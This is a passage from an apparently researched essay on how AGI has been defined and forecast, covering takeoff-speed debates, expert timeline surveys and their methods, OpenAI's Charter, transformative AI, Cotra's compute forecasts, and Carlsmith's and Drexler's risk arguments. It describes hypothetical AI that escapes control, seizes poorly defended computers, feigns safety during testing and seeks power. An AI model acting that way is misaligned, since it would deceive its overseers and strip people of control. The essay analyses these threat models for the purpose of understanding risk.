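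The risk writers disagreed about how hard that would be. Omohundro wrote on the Self-Aware Systems blog that he had "seen no evidence that it's extremely hard", although simple proposals tended to produce the same bad behaviour in a more complicated form. The case for a small target rested on thought experiments, because nobody had yet built a system capable enough to test it.

### A quick escape from human control

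Yudkowsky advised designers to plan for a "hard takeoff" to superintelligence within weeks or hours. He compared this to planning a toll bridge, where a cautious accountant assumes that half the expected number of people will pay to cross, but a cautious engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will. His advice was partly a safety margin, but he also thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome. The first self-improving AI to pass the human level could then have nearly absolute physical power.

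Good's intelligence explosion was the main argument for this view, and the risk writers added others. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected software to be the bottleneck, so there might already be a surplus of computers when someone wrote the right program. They also described humans as the first species able to build a technological civilisation, and possibly the least intelligent that could. Bostrom and Yudkowsky considered a human mind sped up a million times, which would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds.

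Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged an opposing pressure, that the easiest improvements may come first. Bostrom turned this into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does the research itself, its optimisation power grows with its intelligence, and how fast it improves then depends on its recalcitrance.

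The table below gives an invented example of a system that starts at human level, with an ability of 1, and does all its own research. Its optimisation power is proportional to its ability. In each case, ability initially grows at a continuous rate of 69% a year, which would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant.

| As ability grows, recalcitrance... | Time to reach 1,024 times the starting ability |
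|---|---|
| falls in inverse proportion to ability | About 1.4 years |
| stays the same | 10 years |
| rises in proportion to ability | About 1,500 years |

The three systems start out equally capable, and all of them improve themselves. They differ only in how hard the next improvements are, which no one could measure between 2000 and 2014.

### One date or several

If takeoff lasts only days or months, a system becomes human-level, superhuman and able to overpower humanity at almost the same time. A forecaster who expected AGI around 2040, with decades of uncertainty, could use one word for all three stages and would hardly need to specify which one they meant. A system with uneven abilities might learn to hack before it learned to cook, but only weeks before. Bostrom did use separate terms for the stages. As jasmi.news observes, he treated human-level machine intelligence as a milestone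 on the way to superintelligence, where he saw the greatest risks.

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson disputed how fast an AI's abilities would rise in a long debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), in which "foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for making better tools. It planned to keep its improvements to itself until it could suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

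Hanson's real example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson thought if any group could have taken off in this way, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also listed conditions that keep any one competitor from getting far ahead, such as information leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products.

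Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output increases its ability to produce more. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He also thought an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson did not see why AIs would build on their successes any faster than teams of people with tools.

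Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than Hanson claimed. Engelbart's tools helped engineers but didn't change their brains, so people still had to make every improvement. An AI that did the research itself would remove that limit. But Yudkowsky could not point to any software that had improved itself in the way he described. His comparison with human brains involved evolution over vast periods, which is weak evidence of how long a computer program would take.

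In a slow takeoff, AI would meet the different meanings of AGI at different times. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's view as a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which inventions build on one another for decades or centuries. Human-level systems might then be at work for many years before any system outperformed every expert, so a forecast for "AGI" could be right under one meaning and decades too early under another. Several firms would probably have systems of similar strength, which would make it harder for any one system to take control. People could also study flawed goals in weaker systems and try to correct them.

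A "slow" takeoff can still be fast by ordinary standards. The researcher Paul Christiano later took over Hanson's side, and according to SSC Podcast (2022) he predicted that world output will double over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. A slow takeoff also wouldn't guarantee safety. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that unsafe systems "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", in which case extra years of testing would help only if the tests could detect the pretence.

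### Which premises a definition of AGI contains

Only two parts of the argument concern ability: long-term planning and the speed of takeoff. The human-level and superhuman meanings can both include long-term planning, but neither determines the speed of takeoff, which depends on how hard the next improvements are to make.

Survival and resources are useful to a system only if it has a lasting goal that they serve. Tests of ability can't show whether that goal conflicts with human values, because that depends on what the system's makers specified or trained into it.

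Goertzel, who had popularised AGI as a rallying point for open research, reviewed Bostrom's book in a paper also called *Superintelligence* (2015). He summarised the book as a case for heavy regulation and perhaps for confining advanced AI to a few government-approved researchers. Bostrom's argument relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. But the thesis is also a reason not to define AGI as dangerous, because it implies that a highly intelligent system could be obedient or have very modest aims.

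## 2012–2023: surveys that asked experts for a date

While Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups of experts when machines would reach human ability. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain that they avoided terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these would have tied the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues kept this label for their own surveys from 2016 on, but changed its meaning from a human-level milestone to one close to superhuman.

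### Most professions, as well as a typical person

Müller and Bostrom counted a machine as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) if it could do most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should also have explained "most", which could mean most kinds of profession or the professions that most people work in. If 10 of an economy's 100 professions employed 60% of its workers, a machine that could do only those 10 would qualify under the second reading but not the first.

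Four groups received the questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming that science continued without major disruption. They also estimated how likely superintelligence was within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. For this question, superintelligence meant a machine that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

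| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
| Two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 of the most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% | 50% |
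| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on participants from the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies. The mean was 2081 because a few people chose very distant years (the menu of years went up to 5000) and nobody could offset them by choosing a year in the past.

The median respondent gave a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and the median among the most cited authors was 5%. Anyone who shared Yudkowsky's expectation of a hard takeoff should have answered near 100%. Most respondents therefore saw human-level AI and superintelligence as separate events, probably years but not centuries apart, at a time when many people in the risk community used one word for both.

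An earlier survey asked for separate dates for different abilities. According to Müller and Bostrom, 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference gave even odds of a machine passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045.

People who thought the subject misguided may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused and called the questionnaire "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Müller and Bostrom saw no sign in these that the missing experts expected HLMI later, but three answers are too few to settle the question.

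### Every task, better and more cheaply

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21%) responded. The survey defined HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Grace and colleagues still wanted to capture what people called "human-level AI" or "general AI", but they acknowledged that their definition was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's and should, other things being equal, produce later dates.

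A year earlier, Grace (2015) had argued in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that such a machine would not be human-level in any ordinary sense. If an AI's skills develop at different rates, it will be far past human level at many of them by the time it gains the last human skill. A "human-level" AI built in 2015, for example, would have been much better than people at arithmetic.

Suppose people have ten skills, and AI reaches human level at one more of them every five years. It reaches human level at six of the ten, or "most", after 30 years, and at all ten after 50. By then it has had 45 years to improve on the first skill, and it only matches people at the tenth. Changing "most" to "all" therefore delays the milestone by 20 years and means that the machine that reaches it is already superhuman at other skills. Some skills have a ceiling, such as copying out a page without mistakes,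 but the argument holds as long as AI can keep improving at some of the others.

Grace also noted that a machine might replicate human thinking years before it could do so at the price of a human. The survey definition describes the later milestone, since it requires the machine to be cheaper than people. The definition doesn't specify which "human workers" the machine must outperform, so the best surgeon might still be better at surgery than an HLMI.

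### The forecasts from 2016 to 2023

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. In October 2023 the team wrote to researchers who had published in six leading venues and offered each $50. They received 2,778 responses, or 15% of the people they could reach. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

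In 2023 the survey software randomly assigned respondents to different questions about the long-term milestone. Of these respondents, 1,714 gave usable forecasts for HLMI, and another 774 gave forecasts for full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

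| Survey | HLMI: 10% chance | HLMI: 50% chance | FAOL: 10% chance | FAOL: 50% chance | Gap between the 50% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 | 69 years |

Sources differ slightly on two of these dates. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, but later changes to the code and data cleaning moved the date to 2060. The journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gives 2136 for FAOL in the 2016 survey.

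In all three surveys, the forecast date for HLMI was more than sixty years earlier than the one for FAOL, though HLMI should arrive at the same time or later. An occupation is a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beat people at every task would also beat them at every occupation. According to *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post by a former AI Impacts employee, Grace had intended this order.

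Most people who cite the 2023 survey leave out the later date, the one for FAOL. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven reported a forecast, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both.

### How thousands of answers became one date

In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability instead of a single date. Grace and colleagues combined these pairs in three steps.

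1. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%:

   F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with x running from 0 to t/θ

Here t is years from the survey, F(t) is the chance that the milestone has arrived by then, k sets the shape of the curve, θ (theta) stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. A computer finds the k and θ that minimize the squared differences between the curve and the three answers.

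2. For every year, they took the mean of all the individual curves.

3. They reported the year in which this average curve reached 50%.

The first step distorts some answers, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match any two points but usually not three. Adamczewski found one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he used curves that passed through all three points, the combined forecast barely changed. Gamma curves also approach 100% over time, so fitting one to each respondent's answers means assuming that everyone thinks the milestone will happen eventually.

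How the forecasts are averaged matters more. Suppose five people put the chance of FAOL by a certain year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 70% and 100%. The mean is 35% and the median is 5%, and neither describes a view that most of them hold. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real FAOL forecasts for 2080 and 2100, with one large cluster of people near 0% and another near 100%. The 50% date of 2116 therefore reflects disagreement between two groups more than a shared belief that the odds are even.

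Adamczewski prefers to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers and take medians, which gives 2073, although he has very little confidence that medians are better than means. Pooling makes sense if the two definitions are different wordings of one question, but if respondents understood them as different milestones, the pooled date isn't a forecast of either one.

The wording of the time question also had a large effect. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until each one, as in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The other half saw fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, and gave a probability for each. Both versions describe the same curve, so the results should agree. In 2023, however, the forecast for an even chance of HLMI was 17 years away with fixed probabilities and 34 years away with fixed periods. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more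 accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

This complicates comparisons with Müller and Bostrom, who used only fixed probabilities. Among the 2023 respondents who saw that wording, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, or 2043, compared with 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Expert opinion changed more over the decade than these dates suggest, because the two surveys used the same label for different milestones. The earlier group was forecasting typical human performance in most professions, while the later group, which had seen ChatGPT, was forecasting machines that beat workers at everything.

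### What might explain the gap

Because assignment was random, the gap between HLMI and FAOL is very unlikely to come from differences between the two groups. The gap also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting didn't produce it. When respondents were given a probability and asked for a number of years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. When they were given a number of years and asked for a probability, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Something in the questions must have caused the gap, but the questions differed in several ways at once.

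Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The other respondents might have allowed for a war or another catastrophe that stopped progress. But to bring a 30% chance down to 2%, they would need to put the chance of such a disruption within 20 years at roughly 93%. This crude calculation from medians suggests that allowing for disruption can explain only a small part of the gap. The former AI Impacts employee also doubts that most respondents read the wording so closely.

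Respondents may have ignored the instruction about feasibility because "full automation of labour" sounds like something that happens in workplaces, and instead forecast when employers would replace everyone. If so, they expected firms to go on hiring people for more than fifty years after machines could do any job better and more cheaply. Some delay is plausible, but one that long seems unlikely because firms would be paying more for worse work.

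Grace and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The need for capable robots could then explain why they expected occupations to take decades longer to automate. This explanation works better for surgeons than for AI researchers, whose work is almost entirely mental. Respondents expected AI research to take longer to automate than any of the 39 specific tasks in the survey. When they named a job likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics. As AI researchers, they may have understood the difficulties of that work unusually well, or they may have overestimated them.

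The preceding questions may also have affected the answers. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Before giving a date for HLMI, they might have considered folding laundry, sorting long lists of numbers or answering factual questions with the help of the web. Someone who took these as typical would think of a "task" as something short with a clear goal. An occupation also includes vague responsibilities, such as noticing that a project has gone wrong.

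The former AI Impacts employee's best guess is that the explanation is what respondents imagined a task to be. This is the most convincing of the explanations, since it fits both the difficulty of the examples and the late date for AI researchers. The HLMI definition covers everything people do, but in forecasting 2047, respondents may have been thinking of a machine that handles any well-specified assignment. Most people in the risk community would not call such a machine AGI if it couldn't do an AI researcher's job. FAOL, which was forecast for 2116, might then be closer to what they mean.

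The 2023 design cannot confirm this, because the definition, the assumption about disruption and the preceding examples all changed together. Varying each independently would take eight versions of the questionnaire (2 × 2 × 2). Researchers could more easily ask the same people about both milestones, or use the existing data to see whether respondents who were assigned harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI.

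### Danger as a separate question

Neither definition of HLMI mentions goals, so neither survey asked for the arrival date of a dangerous agent. The 2023 respondents did estimate how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. More than 80% thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Respondents rated taking actions to gain power as the least likely trait, and it was the only one with a median below an even chance.

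A commenter on the former employee's post argued that "all tasks" includes management, politics and long-term planning, so automating all of them amounts to an AI takeover, and that respondents may have given late dates for FAOL to avoid admitting this. The survey did not test for that motive. Also, even if machines could do all these tasks, people might not let them. The commenter argued that a firm with a human chief executive would be too slow to compete with one run by AI, but no definition of HLMI or FAOL includes this claim about competition.

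The questions about catastrophe also had wording problems. In 2023, one group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%, although the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. The groups contained different people, so nobody contradicted themselves, but describing a loss of control may have made catastrophe easier to imagine.

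Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace replies in *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of superhuman machines. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the figure, though the figure could still be wrong.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

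The survey dates are now historical, and other panels, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, have since made new forecasts. In 2023 the respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years, by 2045. They gave it an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, by 2050. AI had done both by late 2026, about two decades earlier than forecast.

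The open-problem forecast was already odd in 2023, because it was three years later than the forecast for HLMI, which was supposed to include every task. Few respondents had contradicted themselves, since most of those who gave a date for HLMI had not seen the question about open problems. It was also unclear whether people could solve the Millennium problems, and if they couldn't, the problems might not count as human tasks.

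Respondents expected AI to master mathematics later than almost anything else on the list, including installing the wiring in a new house, which they put 17 years away. They were wrong about how soon AI would master mathematics, and may have been wrong about the order in which it would master other skills. Early success in mathematics and related professions counts directly towards the "most" in Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI. The date of HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it depends on the slowest task, so a breakthrough in mathematics brings it closer only if it also speeds up progress on that task.

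## 2018–2022: definitions by work done, by impact and by danger

The surveys left each respondent to imagine the milestone. Between 2018 and 2022, several people who needed a concept like AGI for practical work tried to specify what mattered about it. OpenAI defined AGI by the work it would do. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra defined the AI they were forecasting by its effect on the world, and Joseph Carlsmith looked for the properties that would make AI dangerous. Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith all worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, so rivalry between camps can't explain why their definitions differ.

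### OpenAI's Charter and the work people do

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". In it, OpenAI promises to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and says it will consider this mission fulfilled even if others achieve it with its help. This is broader than developing AGI, which is how The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described the company's new mission.

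OpenAI's definition leaves several terms open to interpretation. "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that a person directs at every step, but OpenAI doesn't specify how much supervision is too much. "Systems" is plural, so a thousand separate products, each built for one job, might qualify, as they could under Nilsson's employment test. "Outperform" is a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's "at least as well as a typical human", but it applies only to "most" work, not to "every task" as in Grace's surveys. The definition therefore covers as broad a range of tasks as the human-level meaning and requires performance partway to the superhuman one, though how far depends on which humans OpenAI means.

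The phrase "economically valuable work" is the hardest to interpret. Baum and Villasenor read it as including physical jobs, while Togelius reads it as excluding them. In a hypothetical economy, people work 40 hours at desks for $40 an hour and 60 hours on manual tasks for $15 an hour. An AI outperforms them at the work done in 32 of the desk hours and none of the manual ones. That is 80% of desk hours but 32% of all hours, or 51% of all work measured by wages.

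| How one counts the work (invented) | The AI's share | Is it "most"? |
|---|---|---|
| All work, by hours | 32 of 100 hours, or 32% | No |
| All work, by wages | $1,280 of $2,500, or 51% | Barely |
| Desk work only, by hours | 32 of 40 hours, or 80% | Yes |

The same system is well short of AGI on one count and comfortably past it on another.

A list of jobs also needs a date, which the Charter lacks. Karnofsky (2016) gave one in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where his definition counted the tasks that, in 2016, made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.

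The date of the task list matters because the better AI gets at a task, the cheaper the task becomes and the smaller its share of economically valuable work. Suppose people earn $100 in 2018, $60 of it for tasks that AI later does better. Measured against the 2018 list, AI then outperforms people at 60% of the work. But competition between AI companies pushes the price of those tasks down to $5, and people move into other work, some of it new, that pays $95. Measured against the current list, AI does only 5% of the work. If the list is fixed, AGI could therefore arrive while most people still have jobs, much as machines took over most of the farm work of 1800 without ending employment. If the list is kept current, AGI might not arrive until AI picks up new kinds of work about as fast as people invent them.

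These ambiguities have practical consequences because OpenAI has promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the invented economy, a rival about to automate 80% of desk work would trigger the promise if only desk work counts, but not if every hour of work does. OpenAI later also tied parts of its contract with Microsoft to the arrival of AGI. By 2026 the company's stated principles had turned more towards the present, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). In *Our principles*, OpenAI expects periods of working with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

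OpenAI's definition does not include danger. The company aims to build "safe and beneficial AGI", which implies that a system could be AGI without being safe or beneficial.

### Transformative AI

Karnofsky wanted to decide how much Open Philanthropy should spend on risks from AI, so he started from the size of the possible effect. He asked which developments had changed civilisation most, and settled on the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Transformative AI, in his rough definition, is AI that brings about a change at least as large. He also gave a more detailed version, under which AI is transformative if it fits any of three descriptions:

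- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that drives such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most jobs, or more than half of wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a change, for example as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon.

Transformative AI doesn't require a single general system, because the effects of several systems can add up. The industrial revolution came from steam engines, spinning machines, ironworks and much else, none of which could do the others' work. Karnofsky's examples include AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments, and AI that speeds up a few important sciences while remaining limited in others.

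Karnofsky thought that AGI, superintelligence or HLMI as Müller and Bostrom defined it would each probably be transformative, though not certainly, because a machine could match people at everything and still cost too much to be widely used. Transformative AI doesn't have to be any of these, since it can lack most human abilities. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, partly because there were many ways to get there, some of which did not involve replicating most of what a brain does.

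The definition is vague. Open Philanthropy later admitted that most people who came across it misunderstood it, perhaps because of talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that business consultants were already writing about AI transforming companies, a far smaller effect than Karnofsky had in mind. It also discusses surveillance that could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments, and notes that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. Any definition of AI by its impact has this problem. The same program might transform a country that welcomed it and have little effect in one that banned it, so nobody could tell from the program itself whether it was transformative.

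### Cotra's virtual professional

Cotra defined transformative AI by economic growth instead of by comparison with historical revolutions. As she told Filan (2021) in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she counted software, whether one program or a set of programs, as transformative if it made the economy grow ten times faster, doubling output every two and a half years instead of every 25. This means annual growth of about 32% instead of 2.8%. Because the definition left the software's form open, it avoided arguments about whether a machine could love, but Cotra conceded that it also gave people little to picture.

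Cotra's example of a system that would be enough to transform the economy, as AISafety.info reports, was a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as a human. She considered such a program not quite necessary, because a system with gaps could still transform the economy if it was superhuman elsewhere. The program also had to have this effect if released into the world as it was when she wrote. Otherwise the standard would have shifted as earlier AI changed the economy, just as updating the list of jobs shifts the meaning of OpenAI's Charter.

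To make a forecast, Cotra needed something whose cost she could estimate, so she asked when a developer could afford the computation to train a single model, many copies of which would together be transformative. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, and estimated that amount in several ways. Her median estimate for training the model was about 10^28 arithmetic operations when based on what one brain computes from birth to age 32, and about 10^41, or ten trillion times as many, when based on what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons evolved. She weighted these and several intermediate estimates, then projected progress in algorithms, falling computing prices and rising budgets. Her 2020 forecast put the chance of transformative AI at about 8% before 2030, 47%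 before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

The method reintroduced human-like ability into a definition that was meant to do without it. Cotra acknowledged this, and told Filan that her date would be too late if a group of specialised models transformed the economy before any single model could, which she thought might happen. She added that a shortage of training data might make the date too early.

### PASTA

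Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* later focused on one route to transformation, AI that can do essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called this PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He hoped the new name would rid the debate about AGI of some "unnecessary baggage", and he thought this century could be the most important in history even without AGI.

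The word "all" matters because any step that still needs a person limits how fast research can go. If a project takes ten months of human work and AI learns to do nine months' worth almost instantly, the project still takes a month. Research then goes at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes at its share. Once no step needs a person, that limit disappears, and better ideas produce more and better research systems, which produce more ideas. This is Good's intelligence explosion spread across a whole research economy, and it has the same weak point. Some experiments also take a long time whoever runs them.

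Karnofsky expected a collection of systems to do this, though he allowed for a single one. Some AIs might write papers, others design or criticise blueprints, others judge the results, and "manager" AIs assign the work. People would probably develop them separately, for different customers, until together they covered everything.

PASTA does not require the systems to have aims of their own, but Karnofsky explained how they could acquire some. Developers train modern AI by trial and error, without much insight into how it works inside. For example, advances in technology often give a system control over more electric power. If training rewards the system each time that happens, it might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it was very capable. PASTA is defined by its impact, so describing it as a dangerous agent requires a further claim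 about what training produces.

### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

Carlsmith made claims of that kind explicit and gave each one a probability. He could not start from transformative AI, because losing control to AI would itself be a transformation, and that was the outcome he was trying to predict. He also avoided starting from "AGI", because some people use it to mean little more than "you know, the big AI thing". He focused instead on systems that would make power-seeking a serious concern, which he called APS systems. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, plans in pursuit of objectives, and understands what power would allow it to do.

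He deliberately set this bar low. Some APS systems might threaten nobody, and he doubted that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The planning condition is also broad. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets it but lacks the other two properties, because winning at Go brings little power and the program's model of the world covers only the board. A system that plans only after someone gives it a task can qualify too. An APS system therefore need not have any lasting aim. Misaligned aims are introduced later, as steps in an argument about what will happen by 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps are true.

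| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
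| 5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a chance of about 5%. Carlsmith gave his two lowest probabilities to safe systems being hard to build and to humans finally losing control. He thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, and training hard against visible power-seeking might achieve much of that. However, a system might pretend to be safe, or a company might deploy one it had doubts about because its rivals were doing the same.

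AI systems could cause a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, without coming close to disempowering everyone. Carlsmith expected serious accidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps bans, much as nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States. These responses could fail if AI improved very quickly, or if the underlying technical problem remained unsolved as the systems grew more capable.

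Only the 65% in the table is a timeline estimate. The other numbers multiply to about 8%, the chance of catastrophe if people can build APS systems by 2070. Carlsmith invited readers to substitute a different milestone. Someone who thought AGI in the superhuman sense had a 30% chance by 2070 could enter 30%, and the total would fall to about 2.4%. But the other numbers would also need to change, since a system better than everyone at everything would be harder to contain. The new total would also leave out the risk from weaker systems that could still cause a catastrophe.

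In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate steps. Raising the 40% for the difficulty of safety to 80% would account for the change, as would smaller increases in several steps. The original 5% was already imprecise, since his low and high guesses produced totals from about 1% to about 40%.

Multiplying many steps can also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any claim a probability near 100%, so each additional step tends to lower the total. They may also give later steps too low a probability because they fail to imagine how bad things would look if the earlier ones had come true. Carlsmith tested this by compressing the argument into three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only slightly reassuring, because he was used to thinking in six steps and knew their total. The total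 also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the steps is false. For example, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a similar list but replaces strategic awareness with the condition that some systems know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. This condition is closer to what a system would need to behave well in tests and badly afterwards.

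### Drexler's services and the case for agents

Carlsmith's 20% doubt about incentives came mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems would do the work instead. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already developed that possibility at length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He began with the services AI companies offer, such as translation and image recognition, and expected AI to automate more and more human tasks. Those tasks include developing AI, so AI would also develop new services when people wanted them. Drexler argued that a collection of systems able to supply any service on request has general intelligence, even if no part of it is general. He called this comprehensive AI services. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive"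 serves the same purpose as the "G" in AGI.

Drexler's main example was translation. A translation service might contain more knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry than any person has, because that knowledge improves translations. It would still only translate text, and its task would end there. Drexler drew on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, to argue that it can go with goals limited in time and resources. Such goals give a system no reason to protect itself or acquire more resources, so Bostrom's argument that most goals make power useful fails for these systems.

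A full set of services could outperform people at every task and so meet the superhuman meaning of AGI, without any unified agent. Drexler did not think such a world would be safe, because services could empower malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. But he expected the services to come first, so people could use AI security services to constrain later agents.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler, replied in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He was sympathetic to the claim that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he expected unified agents to overtake the services eventually. One reason was that many tasks are hard to divide. To write his reply, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it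 as he went, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. Different services would also need many of the same abilities, so he thought it would be more efficient to build one system that had them all and learned new tasks as quickly as people do.

He also thought that people would gradually hand over control. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. The company might then merge its AIs into one system and tell it to maximise shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. Even if each service stays limited, something has to combine them for new tasks. That overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to carry out long-term plans.

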